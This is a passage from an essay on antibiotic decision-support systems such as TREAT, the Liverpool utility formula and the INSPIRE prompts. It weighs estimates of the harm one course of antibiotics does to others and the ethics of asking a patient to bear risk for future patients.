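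Their recommendations suggest what had annoyed the users. They want the next system to be built into the patient's electronic record, so that doctors enter data once and prescribe from the same screen. They also want it to help with doses and to feel instantaneous. None of the recommendations concerns the ecological costs. TREAT's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether doctors would accept an explicit price on resistance, because they seem to have given up on the software for practical reasons.

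### The Liverpool formula

Howard and colleagues wanted a system whose values came from its users. Their algorithm ranks 13 antibiotics for a patient with a urinary infection by giving each one a score, which they call its utility:

*U* = *p*(*O* + *C* + *S*)

| Term | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| *p* | The predicted chance that the drug is active against the patient's bacterium |
| *O*, outcomes | The patient's predicted risks of *C. difficile* infection and of drug toxicity |
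| *C*, characteristics | Whether the drug is specific to urinary infections, is in Access, is in Reserve and comes in an oral form, plus its price |
| *S*, safety mechanism | Whether the drug comes in an intravenous form, multiplied by a factor for severity of illness |

Each item in the brackets has its own weight. For a desirable feature, a drug gets the full weight if it has the feature and nothing if it doesn't. For an undesirable feature, it gets points for avoiding the problem, so a drug with a 20% predicted risk of toxicity gets 80% of the toxicity weight. Because *p* multiplies the whole bracket, a drug with no chance of working scores zero, no matter how safe, cheap or narrow-spectrum it is.

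The severity factor is e^*a*, where *a* is an illness score from 0 for the least ill patients to 3 for the most ill. As the score goes up, the factor rises from 1 to 2.7, then 7.4, then about 20. Howard and colleagues use it to put effectiveness ahead of other considerations in patients who might die.

In an invented example, two intravenous drugs differ only in their chance of working and in their category, with one in Access and the other in Watch. Access is worth 1 point, an intravenous form is worth 1 point before the severity factor, and everything else adds up to 3. For the least ill patient, the brackets come to 5 for the Access drug and 4 for the Watch drug. If the Watch drug has a 95% chance of working, the Access drug scores higher as long as its chance is above 76%. For the sickest patient, the brackets come to about 24 and 23, so the Access drug needs a chance above 91%.

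The algorithm accepts much less risk for the sake of limiting resistance when the patient is very ill. The threshold formula does something similar as the benefit of treatment, *B*, rises. How much severity should matter is a moral question, but the developers chose how much it matters here. The full expression is e^(*ab*), and they set *b* to 1 without a vote by prescribers, leaving it adjustable so that hospitals could use other severity scores. With the same illness score, the factor for the sickest patients would be only 4.5 if *b* were 0.5, and about 400 if *b* were 2.

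### How little of the formula is about other people

The Liverpool score accounts for population-level harm mainly through the AWaRe categories, with a bonus for Access drugs and a weight against Reserve drugs. Of the 13 drugs in the study, six are in Access, seven are in Watch and none are in Reserve, so the Reserve item contributes the same amount to every drug's bracket.

That leaves one bonus, which a drug either gets or doesn't. Ciprofloxacin and meropenem don't get it because both are in Watch, even though hospitals try much harder to save meropenem, a carbapenem. The bonus is also the same whatever the local level of resistance. The formula doesn't estimate *E*, the harm that a course does to others, so the weight on Access has to represent both the size of that harm and its moral importance.

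The prescribers gave their largest positive weight to drugs specific to urinary infections, which may partly reflect concern for other people. A doctor might prefer such a drug because it suits the patient, or because it saves drugs with wider uses for infections that need them. It's impossible to tell from the weight alone how much each reason mattered.

### Nine minutes of ranking

The weights came from an online exercise that ran from June to October 2024. Each prescriber ranked 13 fictional antibiotics by their suitability for treating urinary infections in the prescriber's usual workplace. The exercise listed each drug's characteristics, such as its toxicity, its AWaRe category and whether it came as a tablet. The researchers invented the drugs so that the reputations of real ones wouldn't influence the rankings, and so that they could vary the characteristics more widely. The exercise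 took nine minutes and 12 seconds on average.

A statistical model then treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of 13 drugs, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. It found the weights that made those choices most likely. Toxicity had the largest negative weight, and price had the least influence.

This is a sensible way to find out which drugs prescribers prefer, but a less direct way to find out how much harm to others should count, because nobody asked them that. A prescriber may rank an Access drug highly because they are concerned about resistance, because the local guideline recommends it, or because they usually prescribe it. The exercise included only clinicians, so patients and the people who might later catch resistant bacteria had no part in setting the weights.

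The 49 included 15 specialists in infectious disease or microbiology, 11 in medical specialties, nine surgeons, nine intensive care doctors and five general practitioners. General practitioners and infection specialists tended to prefer drugs with an oral form. Intensive care and medical specialists tended to prefer intravenous drugs and were the most likely to choose Access drugs. Intensive care doctors were also the least likely to choose Reserve drugs.

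When Howard and colleagues reran the algorithm with each specialty's weights, nitrofurantoin had the highest typical score for most specialties. With the weights of surgeons or intensive care doctors, the top drug was gentamicin, which hospitals give by injection and which can damage the kidneys and hearing. Both drugs are in the Access category, so the specialties disagreed less about resistance than about what the patient should go through.

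The main analysis pooled all 49 prescribers, including three times as many infection specialists as general practitioners. General practitioners treat most of the patients who resemble the woman with mild urinary symptoms, but only five took part, so the weights estimated from their answers alone are very uncertain. The researchers set no target sample size and aimed only to recruit at least one person from each specialty. They suggest that hospitals repeat the exercise with their own staff. That would fix the sampling problem, but it would also let two hospitals with the same bacteria value resistance differently.

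### The Boston simulation

The weights came from Britain, but Howard and colleagues trained their prediction models on a Boston hospital's patient records from 2008 to 2019. Thirteen of the 15 models scored between 0.65 and 0.8 at telling apart patients with and without the outcome, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared the algorithm's first choice with what doctors had prescribed for 336 emergency patients whose urine samples had grown bacteria.

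| Share of all 336 patients | Algorithm | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Drug active against the bacterium | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Drug active and in Access | 75.6% | 11.9% |
| Drug active and available in oral form | 69.0% | 22.6% |
| Drug active and available in intravenous form | 31.2% | 65.8% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance. The other differences are far too large to be chance and, taken at face value, show that the algorithm moves most patients to preferred drugs without covering fewer infections. Howard and colleagues present this as a way to help countries meet the United Nations target for Access drugs to make up 70% of antibiotic use.

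The algorithm mostly chose nitrofurantoin for the least ill patients and piperacillin-tazobactam, a broad-spectrum intravenous drug in the Watch group, for the sickest. Doctors made similar choices for both groups. They differed from the algorithm on the patients in between, where it identified more who could have had nitrofurantoin or another Access drug.

The comparison is partly unfair to the doctors. The WHO introduced the AWaRe categories in 2017, and nearly four fifths of the 336 patients came from earlier years, so their doctors can't have been aiming for the Access category. Nearly half the patients also had no recorded diagnosis of urinary infection. A doctor who gave vancomycin to a feverish patient may have been worried about an infection in the lungs or blood, but the simulation scores that choice only against what grew in the urine. Howard and colleagues repeated the analysis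 on 112 patients with a recorded urinary infection and known allergies, though, and the main results held.

Nitrofurantoin reaches useful levels in urine but not in the kidneys or blood, so it can fail a patient whose infection has spread, even if a laboratory reports the bacterium as susceptible. The algorithm considered general severity but not where in the urinary tract the infection was. Howard and colleagues suggest removing nitrofurantoin from the options when a doctor suspects a kidney infection, which would probably slightly lower the share of patients on Access drugs.

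### Why the Liverpool algorithm can't recommend waiting

A third of the patients in the simulation had no recorded symptom that might point to a urinary infection. Some of them may have had harmless bacteria in their urine and needed no antibiotic. The algorithm could not recommend giving none, because it assumes a doctor has already decided to treat.

The formula always picks a drug, because no drug can score below zero and giving nothing has no score. Howard and colleagues designed it this way because they lacked the data to judge whether treatment was needed. For the woman with mild symptoms, the algorithm would pick a drug, very likely nitrofurantoin. It puts a value on choosing a drug that promotes less resistance but none on avoiding the course altogether, although TREAT could put a value on avoiding it two decades earlier.

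### INSPIRE's 10% threshold

The INSPIRE prompts also do not address whether to treat a patient. They recommend a standard drug when the risk of a resistant infection is below 10%, and they apply to adults outside intensive care during the first three days in hospital. The bacteria counted towards the risk depend on the drug the doctor has ordered. They are methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* for vancomycin, *Pseudomonas* for cefepime, and either resistant *Pseudomonas* or bacteria with enzymes that destroy many related antibiotics for a carbapenem. The doctor can switch to the standard drug with one click or refuse.

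The risk estimates for urinary infections came from 304,584 earlier patients and more than 50 pieces of information, including past resistant infections and how common resistance was at each hospital. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) report in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* that an expert panel recommended the 10% cutoff, but they don't give the panel's reasoning. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for the trial. Both the agency and HCA Healthcare, the private company that runs the hospitals, helped design it.

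Gohil and colleagues defend the 10% figure as a way to deal with doctors' differing "risk tolerance". That is an advantage if American hospital doctors vary as much as the Danish clinics did. But they also say 10% may be too cautious, since American guidelines accept a common drug for urinary infections until local resistance to it reaches 20%. Moving to 20% would double the implied value of avoiding a broad course, if the benefit of covering a resistant infection stayed the same.

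The research group used the same 10% threshold in three further trials. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024) again attributes it to an expert panel. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025) and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* (2025) apply it to other types of infection.

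A single cutoff has the same drawback as ARMD-Predict's 95% target. If missing a resistant pneumonia does more harm than missing a resistant urinary infection, using 10% for both means placing a higher value on avoiding a broad drug in pneumonia. The cutoff is also the same for vancomycin and carbapenems, though the case for sparing carbapenems is usually thought stronger. Excluding intensive care patients removes the most extreme differences in severity. The Liverpool algorithm accounts for such differences with its severity factor.

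### Results from the INSPIRE hospitals

All four trials randomly assigned hospitals to routine stewardship or to the prompts plus staff education and feedback on prescribing. The main outcome was days of treatment with extended-spectrum drugs in the first three days. Two such drugs given on one day counted as two days of treatment.

| Infection | Hospitals | Patients in the trial period | Fall in extended-spectrum treatment compared with routine stewardship |
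|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 59 | 55,412 | 17% |
| Pneumonia | 59 | 44,780 | 28% |
| Abdominal | 92 | 105,004 | 35% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 60,725 | 28% |

These effects are large for a stewardship programme, and the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence for TREAT or the Liverpool algorithm. A later analysis of all four trials found that the benefit continued through the hospital stay (reported in CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*). Gohil, quoted by ContagionLive (2025), attributes this to doctors tending to stay with the treatment they started.

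The prompt itself changed few orders. In the urinary trial, doctors who saw a prompt switched only 267 of 2,592 patients, about one in ten, to a standard drug. Most of the reduction came before a prompt appeared, because doctors in the prompt hospitals were less likely to order an extended-spectrum drug in the first place (13.3% against 18.8%). They may have learned from earlier prompts which patients were at low risk, or the education and feedback may have changed their prescribing. Gohil and colleagues believe the prompts mattered most, but the trial tested these measures together and can't separate their effects.

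The urinary trial found no significant differences in safety. In the trial period, 3.7% of patients in hospitals using the prompts moved to intensive care, compared with 4.0% under routine stewardship, and about 10% in each group later needed a broader drug. The pneumonia trial found no significant difference in length of stay or time to intensive care, and the skin trial found no evidence that the prompts worsened either.

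The abdominal trial is less reassuring. Length of stay met the standard the researchers had set, but the result for intensive care transfers was indeterminate. The estimated transfer rate was 10% higher with the prompts, with a 90% interval from 1% lower to 23% higher. This result does not support the paper's conclusion that the prompts cut extended-spectrum treatment "without increasing ICU transfers".

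Averages over whole hospitals can also hide harm to the few patients whose treatment changed. In the urinary trial, the share of patients who got any extended-spectrum drug in the first three days fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to routine stewardship, or about one patient in 18. If some of these patients did worse, averaging their results with those of the other 17 in every 18 would dilute the effect.

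The safety results also don't show that 10% is the right cutoff. More than 94% of the patients with urinary infections fell below it, and fewer than 6% of those went on to grow a resistant organism, so the typical low-risk patient was well below the cutoff. The trial is good evidence that standard drugs are safe for such patients, but much weaker evidence that they are safe for a patient with a 9% risk, who is the one affected if the panel's cutoff is too high.

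None of the four trials measured resistance in other patients as an outcome. The papers' case for narrower drugs is partly that they are better for the patient being treated. If a broad drug harms that patient enough, a 10% threshold could be justified without giving any weight to other people. Checking this would require estimating the harm to the patient separately from the harm to everyone else, as TREAT's developers tried to do.

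## How much harm one course of antibiotics does to other people

TREAT, the Liverpool algorithm and the INSPIRE prompts don't use a measurement of *E*, the harm that one course does to other people, though a weighting needs some measure of this harm to multiply. Economists have tried to estimate it in dollars. Their central estimates range from about 30 cents to more than $130 a course, and much of the gap comes from differences in method.

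### Total harm and the harm of one more course

The best-known figures, such as the 1.14 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2021, describe the total harm that would be avoided if resistance disappeared. A doctor deciding about one patient needs to know the marginal harm, which is how much one more course adds to that total.

Dividing the total harm by the number of courses gives the average harm per course, which equals the harm added by one more course only if harm rises in proportion to use. Suppose 1,000 courses a year cause $10,000 of harm in a town, an average of $10 each. The next course adds about $20 if harm grows with the square of use, and about $5 if it grows with the square root. Where nearly all the local bacteria already resist a drug, one more course of it may change very little.

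*Quantifying the economic cost of antibiotic resistance* (Jit, Ng and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 110 studies. Most compared the costs of hospital patients who had resistant infections with those of similar patients who didn't. These comparisons show what a resistant infection costs, but not how many such infections a course of antibiotics causes.

That second number is hard to estimate because resistant bacteria take time to spread, so today's resistance may reflect years of earlier prescribing. Doctors also avoid a drug once they know that local bacteria resist it, so high resistance can occur alongside low use.

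Using one antibiotic can also affect resistance to others. Jit and colleagues cite evidence that heavier use of amoxicillin, usually for respiratory infections, is associated with more resistance to trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin in urinary *E. coli*, while heavier use of nitrofurantoin is associated with less resistance to trimethoprim and amoxicillin. These associations may not be causal, but a model that links each drug only to resistance to that drug would miss them.

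The same course can do more harm in one place than another. Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, point out that sanitation and infection control strongly affect how far resistant bacteria spread. Cutting antibiotic use in high-risk settings works much better when staff also prevent the bacteria from passing between people.

Nobody is sure how much of the damage is reversible. Resistance sometimes fails to decline when doctors prescribe less, even though resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than susceptible ones without the drug. If the damage is permanent, each course uses up some of the drug's limited effectiveness, which harms everyone who would have needed it later. Curing an infection can also benefit other people by stopping its spread, but Jit and colleagues think the harm from resistance usually outweighs this benefit.

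### Attempts to price a course

Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016) estimate in *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed* that each outpatient antibiotic prescription in the United States adds $13 to the cost of resistance, with a range of $3 to $95. Hospital care accounts for about $9 of this. To calculate that portion, they started from an estimate that patients with resistant infections cost American hospitals $41 billion a year, and attributed 35% of that to the resistance itself. They assigned 20% of that amount to human use of antibiotics, because animals receive the other 80% by weight, and 80% of the human share to outpatients. They then divided the result by 263 million prescriptions. The rest of the $13 covers more expensive drugs and stewardship staff.

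The result depends heavily on the assumption that a kilogram of antibiotics given to animals contributes as much to antibiotic resistance in people as a kilogram given to people. If animal use contributed nothing, the hospital component would be five times as large. Michaelidis and colleagues also assumed that every prescription does equal harm. As a check, they counted a broad-spectrum prescription as twice as harmful as a narrow-spectrum one, which gave $17 for the broad and $9 for the narrow. They chose the factor of two arbitrarily, so these figures are not evidence that broad-spectrum drugs do twice the harm.

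In *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed*, Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate a separate cost for each drug. For each of five bacteria, they multiplied the yearly cost of resistance by a factor for human antibiotic use, then divided by the number of doses of the drugs they thought responsible. Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) cost the United States about $6 billion a year. With a factor of 0.37 and 4.8 billion doses, the cost is 46 cents a dose. A drug's total cost per dose is the sum of these figures for all the bacteria it affects.

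| Drug group | One course in Thailand (range) | One course in the United States (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Quinolones, such as ciprofloxacin | $19.50 ($5.50–$60.00) | $17.40 ($2.10–$51.20) |
| Carbapenems | $12.80 ($3.90–$40.10) | $2.70 ($0.40–$7.60) |
| Narrow-spectrum penicillins | $2.80 ($0.40–$7.60) | $18.60 ($2.20–$54.90) |
| Macrolides | $0.30 ($0.00–$0.80) | $1.70 ($0.20–$5.00) |

In the American column, a narrow penicillin does about seven times as much harm as a carbapenem, the reverse of what stewardship programmes assume. This result comes mostly from how the study was set up. Shrestha and colleagues listed narrow penicillins among the drugs that promote MRSA, which accounts for most of the American cost, and left carbapenems off. They also priced only the present burden of resistance, while the main reason to spare carbapenems is to keep them effective in future. Software that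 used these prices would steer American patients towards carbapenems, the drugs hospitals most want to save.

The factor for human use, 0.37, is a weak point too. It is the correlation between antibiotic use and resistance across 44 countries. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, so 0.37 doesn't mean that human use causes 37% of the resistance.

The prices also contain a value judgement. Shrestha and colleagues valued each death by lost production, using national income per person, so a death in the United States counts almost ten times as much as one in Thailand. If *E* came from this method, setting *w* to 1 in order to count everyone equally would not achieve that.

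Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier estimates of the cost of resistance. One was $35 for a course of amoxicillin in the United States. The other, from a German hospital, was €5 or €15 for one day's dose of a cephalosporin, depending on the type.

The newest figures don't narrow the range. Oppong, Gill and Roy (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing*, evaluated a rapid test for British patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. They say there is "currently no consensus" on how to include resistance, and their main estimate of its cost is £105.76 per prescription. They took a forecast that resistance will cost the world $100 trillion over 35 years, divided the yearly average by about 8 billion prescriptions, and multiplied the result by Shrestha and colleagues' factor of 0.37. This method attributes to today's prescriptions losses that later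 prescriptions will partly cause.

As an alternative, they used £7.45 for a broad drug and £14.89 for a narrow one. These are Shrestha and colleagues' American prices for penicillins converted into pounds, and they keep the odd ranking of the narrow drug above the broad one. The test saved money at every price, so the choice did not affect the conclusion.

A model by Aritra Jana and colleagues comes closer to estimating the harm from one more course. According to AMR Insights' *Antimicrobial resistance as an economic externality* (2026), the model suggests that antibiotic use in Europe should fall by about 8.6%, and that a tax of roughly $0.775 a dose would help achieve this. In textbook economics, the ideal tax on a harmful product equals the harm that one more unit does to others. By that rule, a ten-dose course would do about $8 of harm to other people, though the proposal also depends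 on spending the revenue on diagnostics and stewardship.

### What the range does to a threshold

Oppong and colleagues use a British benchmark that values a year of full health at £20,000, or about £55 a day. Suppose a patient has a cough, and an antibiotic would save the equivalent of one day of full health if the cause is bacterial. This example ignores side effects and counts harm to others equally with harm to the patient. If one course does £7.45 of harm to others, the antibiotic is worth giving when the chance of a bacterial cause is above about 14%. If it does £105.76 of harm, that is nearly twice the largest possible benefit, and the patient should never get an antibiotic, however certain the diagnosis.

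The two prices differ by a factor of 14. People's views on how much strangers should count might easily differ by a smaller factor, so a dispute over a system's recommendations could appear to be about *w* but really be about *E*.

Ribers and Ullrich's Danish model has the same limit. If the social harm from a prescription exceeds the harm from sickness while waiting, no patient should get an antibiotic before the test result. They set this possibility aside because it fits neither the Danish guidelines nor what the doctors did. That is reasonable in a study of prescribing, but the mismatch shows only that doctors behave as if *E* were fairly small.

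### Harm that stays with the patient

All these prices assume that one course harms society in general. Jamrozik and Heriot think this assumption is misleading, and they trace part of it to Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. In 1945 Fleming warned that a person who took too little penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, which could pass between people until they killed somebody. He held the "thoughtless person playing with penicillin treatment" morally responsible for the death.

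This does happen, for example with gonorrhoea. But most resistance from medical use arises among bacteria that the doctor wasn't trying to treat, such as those in the gut. Taking more of the drug makes that worse. Healthy people can also carry resistant bacteria for years without symptoms. A course may leave the patient with a resistant strain, which passes to a relative who never falls ill, and then to someone who does. Estimating *E* means adding up a great many small chances of this kind, and nobody can trace the victim's infection back to the prescription.

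Carrying resistant bacteria can harm people even if it never causes an infection. People whom a hospital identifies as carriers may have trouble getting care, face restrictions on their work or suffer from stigma. The prices above don't include these harms.

Jamrozik and Heriot also object to the common comparison with overfishing, in which each person gains by taking more and everybody ends up worse off. Unlike a fisherman who catches more fish, a patient who takes more antibiotics soon stops gaining. The benefit is greatest when the doctor is sure the infection is bacterial, and it shrinks as doctors treat less certain cases. The risks of allergy, organ damage and *C. difficile* stay roughly the same, so past some point an extra course does the patient more harm than good.

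Resistance falls heavily on the patient who took the antibiotics. People who have recently taken antibiotics are much more likely than others to carry resistant bacteria and to have a resistant infection. Some studies find this link in individuals but no link between a community's antibiotic use and its level of resistance. Jamrozik and Heriot suggest that where bacteria spread poorly, a person's use of antibiotics mainly depletes their own lifetime supply of working drugs.

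This is a good argument against assigning the same national average harm to every patient's treatment. It is weaker on a crowded ward, where bacteria pass easily between patients. Jamrozik and Heriot also don't estimate how much of the harm falls on the patient and how much on everyone else.

### Resistance after the right drug

Stracy, Snitser and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, directly measured the effect on the treated patient. They used records from Maccabi, an Israeli healthcare provider, for 140,349 urinary infections and 7,365 wound infections that doctors had treated with a single antibiotic. They focused on patients who were treated appropriately, with a drug their infection was susceptible to.

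Even when the bacteria were susceptible to the prescribed drug, 9.2% of urinary infections and 5.1% of wound infections came back within four weeks. Among all urinary infections that returned after treatment, over 30% had changed from susceptible to resistant to the drug the patient had just taken. This amounts to roughly three resistant recurrences for every 100 urinary infections treated. After ciprofloxacin, the share of recurrences that had become resistant was 59%. Compared with no treatment, a drug the bacteria were susceptible to made recurrence less likely overall but made resistant recurrence more likely.

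Stracy and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 1,113 *E. coli* samples from 510 patients whose urinary infections had returned, to find out where the resistance came from. A different strain had replaced the original in 93% of the infections that had become resistant, compared with 19% of those whose resistance hadn't changed. *E. coli* readily mutates to resist ciprofloxacin in the laboratory, yet all 31 infections that became resistant to ciprofloxacin involved a new strain. In no case had the original strain become resistant through a point mutation, a change to a single letter of its DNA.

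The new strains probably came from the patients' own gut bacteria, though the researchers didn't look for them there. Old laboratory results fit this explanation. Patients with an earlier infection that resisted the prescribed drug were much more likely to have a resistant recurrence, and cultures up to four years old still helped to predict it. Past cultures predicted resistance far better than past antibiotic purchases did.

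Stracy and colleagues then trained a model for each drug on patients' age, sex, earlier infections and risk factors such as pregnancy and catheter use, and tested it on later cases. In 77% of the urinary infections, another drug that would also have worked carried a lower predicted risk of resistance than the one the doctor chose. Always picking the drug with the lowest predicted risk would have cut resistant recurrences by an estimated 70% for urinary infections and 74% for wounds. Choosing at random among drugs that the patient's earlier bacteria hadn't resisted would also have helped, but less.

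Because a policy like that might move many patients onto a few drugs, the researchers also tested a version that kept each drug's share of prescriptions the same and changed only which patient got which drug. The estimated reduction was still 48% for both kinds of infection.

The 48% figure is more useful for judging the effect on other people. Under the unrestricted policy, the safest choice for a patient could be a broad-spectrum antibiotic that their bacteria have rarely been exposed to, and heavier use of that drug might do more harm elsewhere. The restricted policy keeps the population's overall mix of drugs the same, and fewer patients end up with a resistant infection that they could pass on.

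These estimates come from old records, and the software did not choose any patient's drug. The models also compare drugs that laboratory tests have already shown to work, so they apply less directly to empirical treatment. Stracy and colleagues did not follow anyone whom the patients might have infected, but they did estimate the kind of harm that TREAT counted as later failure in the same patient. Reducing that harm helps both the patient and anyone who might catch the resistant strain.

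### Where the patient's interest and other people's interests conflict

A conflict exists only if an antibiotic would leave the patient better off on balance but do more harm than good once the harm to others is counted. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, states this condition formally. In the notation of the threshold formula, *pB* must be greater than *c* but less than *c* + *wE*. With the invented figures for mild illness and a weighting of 1, the chance of infection must be between 5% and 15%. Below that range the patient is better off without the drug, and above it treatment is worthwhile even after counting the harm to others.

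The patient's interests and other people's most clearly align when the illness is purely viral, because an antibiotic can then only do harm. Jamrozik and Heriot report that almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospital offer the patient no benefit. A system could advise against these even if it gave no weight to resistance.

Waiting to prescribe is sometimes better for the patient even when a bacterial infection is possible. Modlin (2024), in *How to Mitigate Community Harms of Antibacterial Resistance With Patient-Centered Care*, uses the example of patients in hospital with COVID-19. About 7% also had a bacterial infection, yet between 50% and 90% received antibiotics early in the pandemic. Modlin scores treating a bacterial infection at +100 and missing one at −150. Giving antibiotics to a patient without a bacterial infection scores −20, and withholding them from that patient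 scores +5 for avoiding a resistant infection later. With a 7% chance of bacterial infection, the expected score is −11.6 for prescribing and −5.85 for waiting.

The scores imply a threshold of about 9%, so the margin is thin. Modlin also acknowledges that they are subjective. The −20 reflects a study in which 20% of hospital patients on antibiotics had an adverse event, but many of those events would do far less damage than an untreated bacterial pneumonia. If the average harm were −10, prescribing would be better for the patient, and the only possible reason to wait would be the benefit to others. How carefully someone has measured the side effects can therefore affect whether the patient's interests appear to conflict with other people's.

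In the choice between a narrow and a broad drug, the patient's interests usually conflict only partly with other people's, because the narrow drug has advantages for the patient too but is more likely to fail. Once the laboratory shows that both drugs would work, most of the conflict disappears, and switching to the narrow one is usually good for everyone. Stopping an unnecessarily long course is also usually good for everyone, and Jamrozik and Heriot consider such courses very common.

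The patient's interest still conflicts with other people's when the drug offers a small chance of a serious benefit. For example, an older man might have a fever that is almost certainly viral, but with a 1% chance of a dangerous bacterial infection. With the invented figures for severe illness, his expected benefit from an antibiotic is 1, his expected harm from side effects is 0.5 and the harm to others is 1. He therefore has a net gain of 0.5, but counting the harm to others turns it into a net loss of 0.5.

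Jamrozik and Heriot argue that difficult trade-offs of this kind account for a tiny fraction of the global burden of resistant disease, and that policy should concentrate on cutting useless prescriptions and stopping bacteria from spreading. They may well be right about policy, but a decision-support system also has to advise on the difficult cases, and those are the cases where its weighting changes the advice.

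The woman with mild urinary symptoms is one of them, since her 12% chance of infection falls between 5% and 15%. If waiting is a mistake, she will probably just be uncomfortable for longer, while the older man could die, even though their cases look much alike on paper.

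## Whether one patient may be asked to bear a risk for others

Withholding an antibiotic that would help a patient leaves that patient worse off for the sake of strangers. Hospital doctors already make this trade. They often start patients with moderate or severe infections on a narrower antibiotic than the broadest available, partly to slow resistance, and accept a slightly higher chance that it won't work. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra defended the practice in 2012. Leibovici and Paul had worked on TREAT, so they weren't neutral about software that does this kind of weighing.

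### The argument from future patients

Their argument has four steps:

1. Future patients have a right not to be harmed, and resistance harms them.
2. Nobody knows who these patients will be, so doctors have a duty to protect their rights and weigh them against those of the present patient.
3. A collective decision, such as a guideline or a decision-support system, is a convenient way to do the weighing.
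4. Future resistance should count for less when the present patient is very severely ill.

Whether the patient must also agree to the trade is a separate question.

The right in the first step can't be absolute. Every course of antibiotics may add something to resistance, so an absolute right would forbid doctors to use them even to cure meningitis. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra avoid this result because they only ask doctors to weigh the right against the present patient's. The right must then count for something, but how much is left open. Littmann and Viens (2015), in *The Ethical Significance of Antimicrobial Resistance*, think there may be no truly sustainable way to use antibiotics in the long run, and that people may owe future generations good management of the problem more than a solution to it.

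Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic fails to help the current patient, but one who prescribes it contributes very slightly to harming a future patient. The distinction therefore favours the future patient, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that duty-based ethics must favour the current one. The usual answer is that the doctor has taken on a special duty to help the current patient but not the future one.

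The second step is sound to the extent that someone should represent the people whom resistance will harm. They can't come to the clinic to object. Some of them aren't born yet, though the next person to catch a resistant strain may be in the next bed. But it doesn't follow that doctors should represent them, because a health ministry or a legislature could too.

Deciding collectively has more than convenience in its favour, because a rule that covers thousands of patients has a more predictable effect than one prescription, which leaves something definite to weigh. A single course may do no harm to others, for example if the patient never passes resistant bacteria on. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *Antimicrobial Footprints, Fairness, and Collective Harm*, makes the related point that a person's "antimicrobial footprint", the extent to which their actions are causally linked to antibiotic use,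 does not necessarily measure how much they contribute to resistance.

A rule can also be in everyone's interest before they know whether it will help or harm them. Suppose that starting with narrower drugs adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per infection, and that people have ten such infections in a lifetime. The policy then adds about 1 in 1,000 to each person's lifetime risk of death. If it also lowers their lifetime risk of dying from a resistant infection by 2 in 1,000, everyone gains by adopting it. These figures are invented, and the argument works only when the people who bear the added risk also receive the benefit. An 85-year-old who gets a narrower drug today will probably not live long enough to benefit much.

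### Whether severe illness should lower the weighting

Leibovici, Paul and Ezra considered using a discount rate to give present patients priority. A discount rate gives a harm less weight the later it happens. At 3% a year, a death 20 years from now counts a little over half as much as a death today. They concluded that discounting doesn't address the plight of someone who is desperately ill now. The rate is the same whether the present patient has a mild cough or is in septic shock.

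They preferred to let the ratio between present and future patients depend on how ill the present patient is. The threshold formula already depends on severity through the benefit of treatment, *B*, but their proposal also lowers the weighting, *w*, for sicker patients. With the invented figures, halving a weighting of 1 for the severely ill patient would lower the threshold from 1.5% to 1%. The severity factor in the Liverpool algorithm has a broadly similar effect.

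This extra reduction needs its own justification. The severity of the patient's illness isn't enough, because the people who die of resistant infections are severely ill too. If severe illness makes one patient's survival count for more, it should do the same for theirs, and the ratio would not change.

A better defence is that withholding the drug puts one person at substantial risk, whereas prescribing it spreads very small risks over many people. Someone who thinks it unfair to put a heavy burden on one person has a reason to lower *w* as the stakes for that person rise, even if the total harm is the same. People who care only about total harm will reject this, and will hold that severity should count only by increasing *B*.

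### Mertz and Mertz's reply

Mertz and Mertz (2012), in *Comment on: Ethical dilemmas in antibiotic treatment*, agreed that less than maximal treatment can be justified but objected to how Leibovici and colleagues had argued for it. They thought the argument relied on two incompatible theories, utilitarianism and principlism. Utilitarianism aims only to produce as much total benefit (utility) as possible. Principlism, the usual framework in medical ethics, has four principles, none of which may become absolute: respect for autonomy, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and justice. A principlist values autonomy in itself, whereas a utilitarian cares about it only to the extent that violating it lowers total utility.

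On their account, the special treatment of life-threatening illness needn't be an exception, because a principlist weighs the duty not to harm against the other principles in every case, and that duty would very likely outweigh them when the patient might die. They also think principlists may use cost-effectiveness calculations to aid judgement, but not to replace it.

They are right about the inconsistency, but correcting it doesn't help much with setting a weighting. Principlists balance the four principles case by case, which doesn't give a programmer a general rate for trading one principle against another. Someone would have to collect verdicts on many cases and find a threshold that fits them. Utilitarians do have a formula, but Mertz and Mertz point out that its utility may include more than health. If many people want a health service that always asks for their consent, a policy of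 quietly limiting antibiotics could fail on utilitarian grounds.

They add that some broad-spectrum drugs might count as a scarce resource, which a hospital may reserve for the patients who need it most, such as transplant recipients. They note that respect for autonomy, as medicine understands it today, doesn't include a duty to do everything a patient wants. The comparison with scarcity is only partly apt. When a hospital has one liver and two patients who need it, giving it to one denies it to the other. Giving a patient a carbapenem today leaves plenty for later patients, but makes it slightly more likely that their infections will resist the drug.

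### The doctor's duty to this patient

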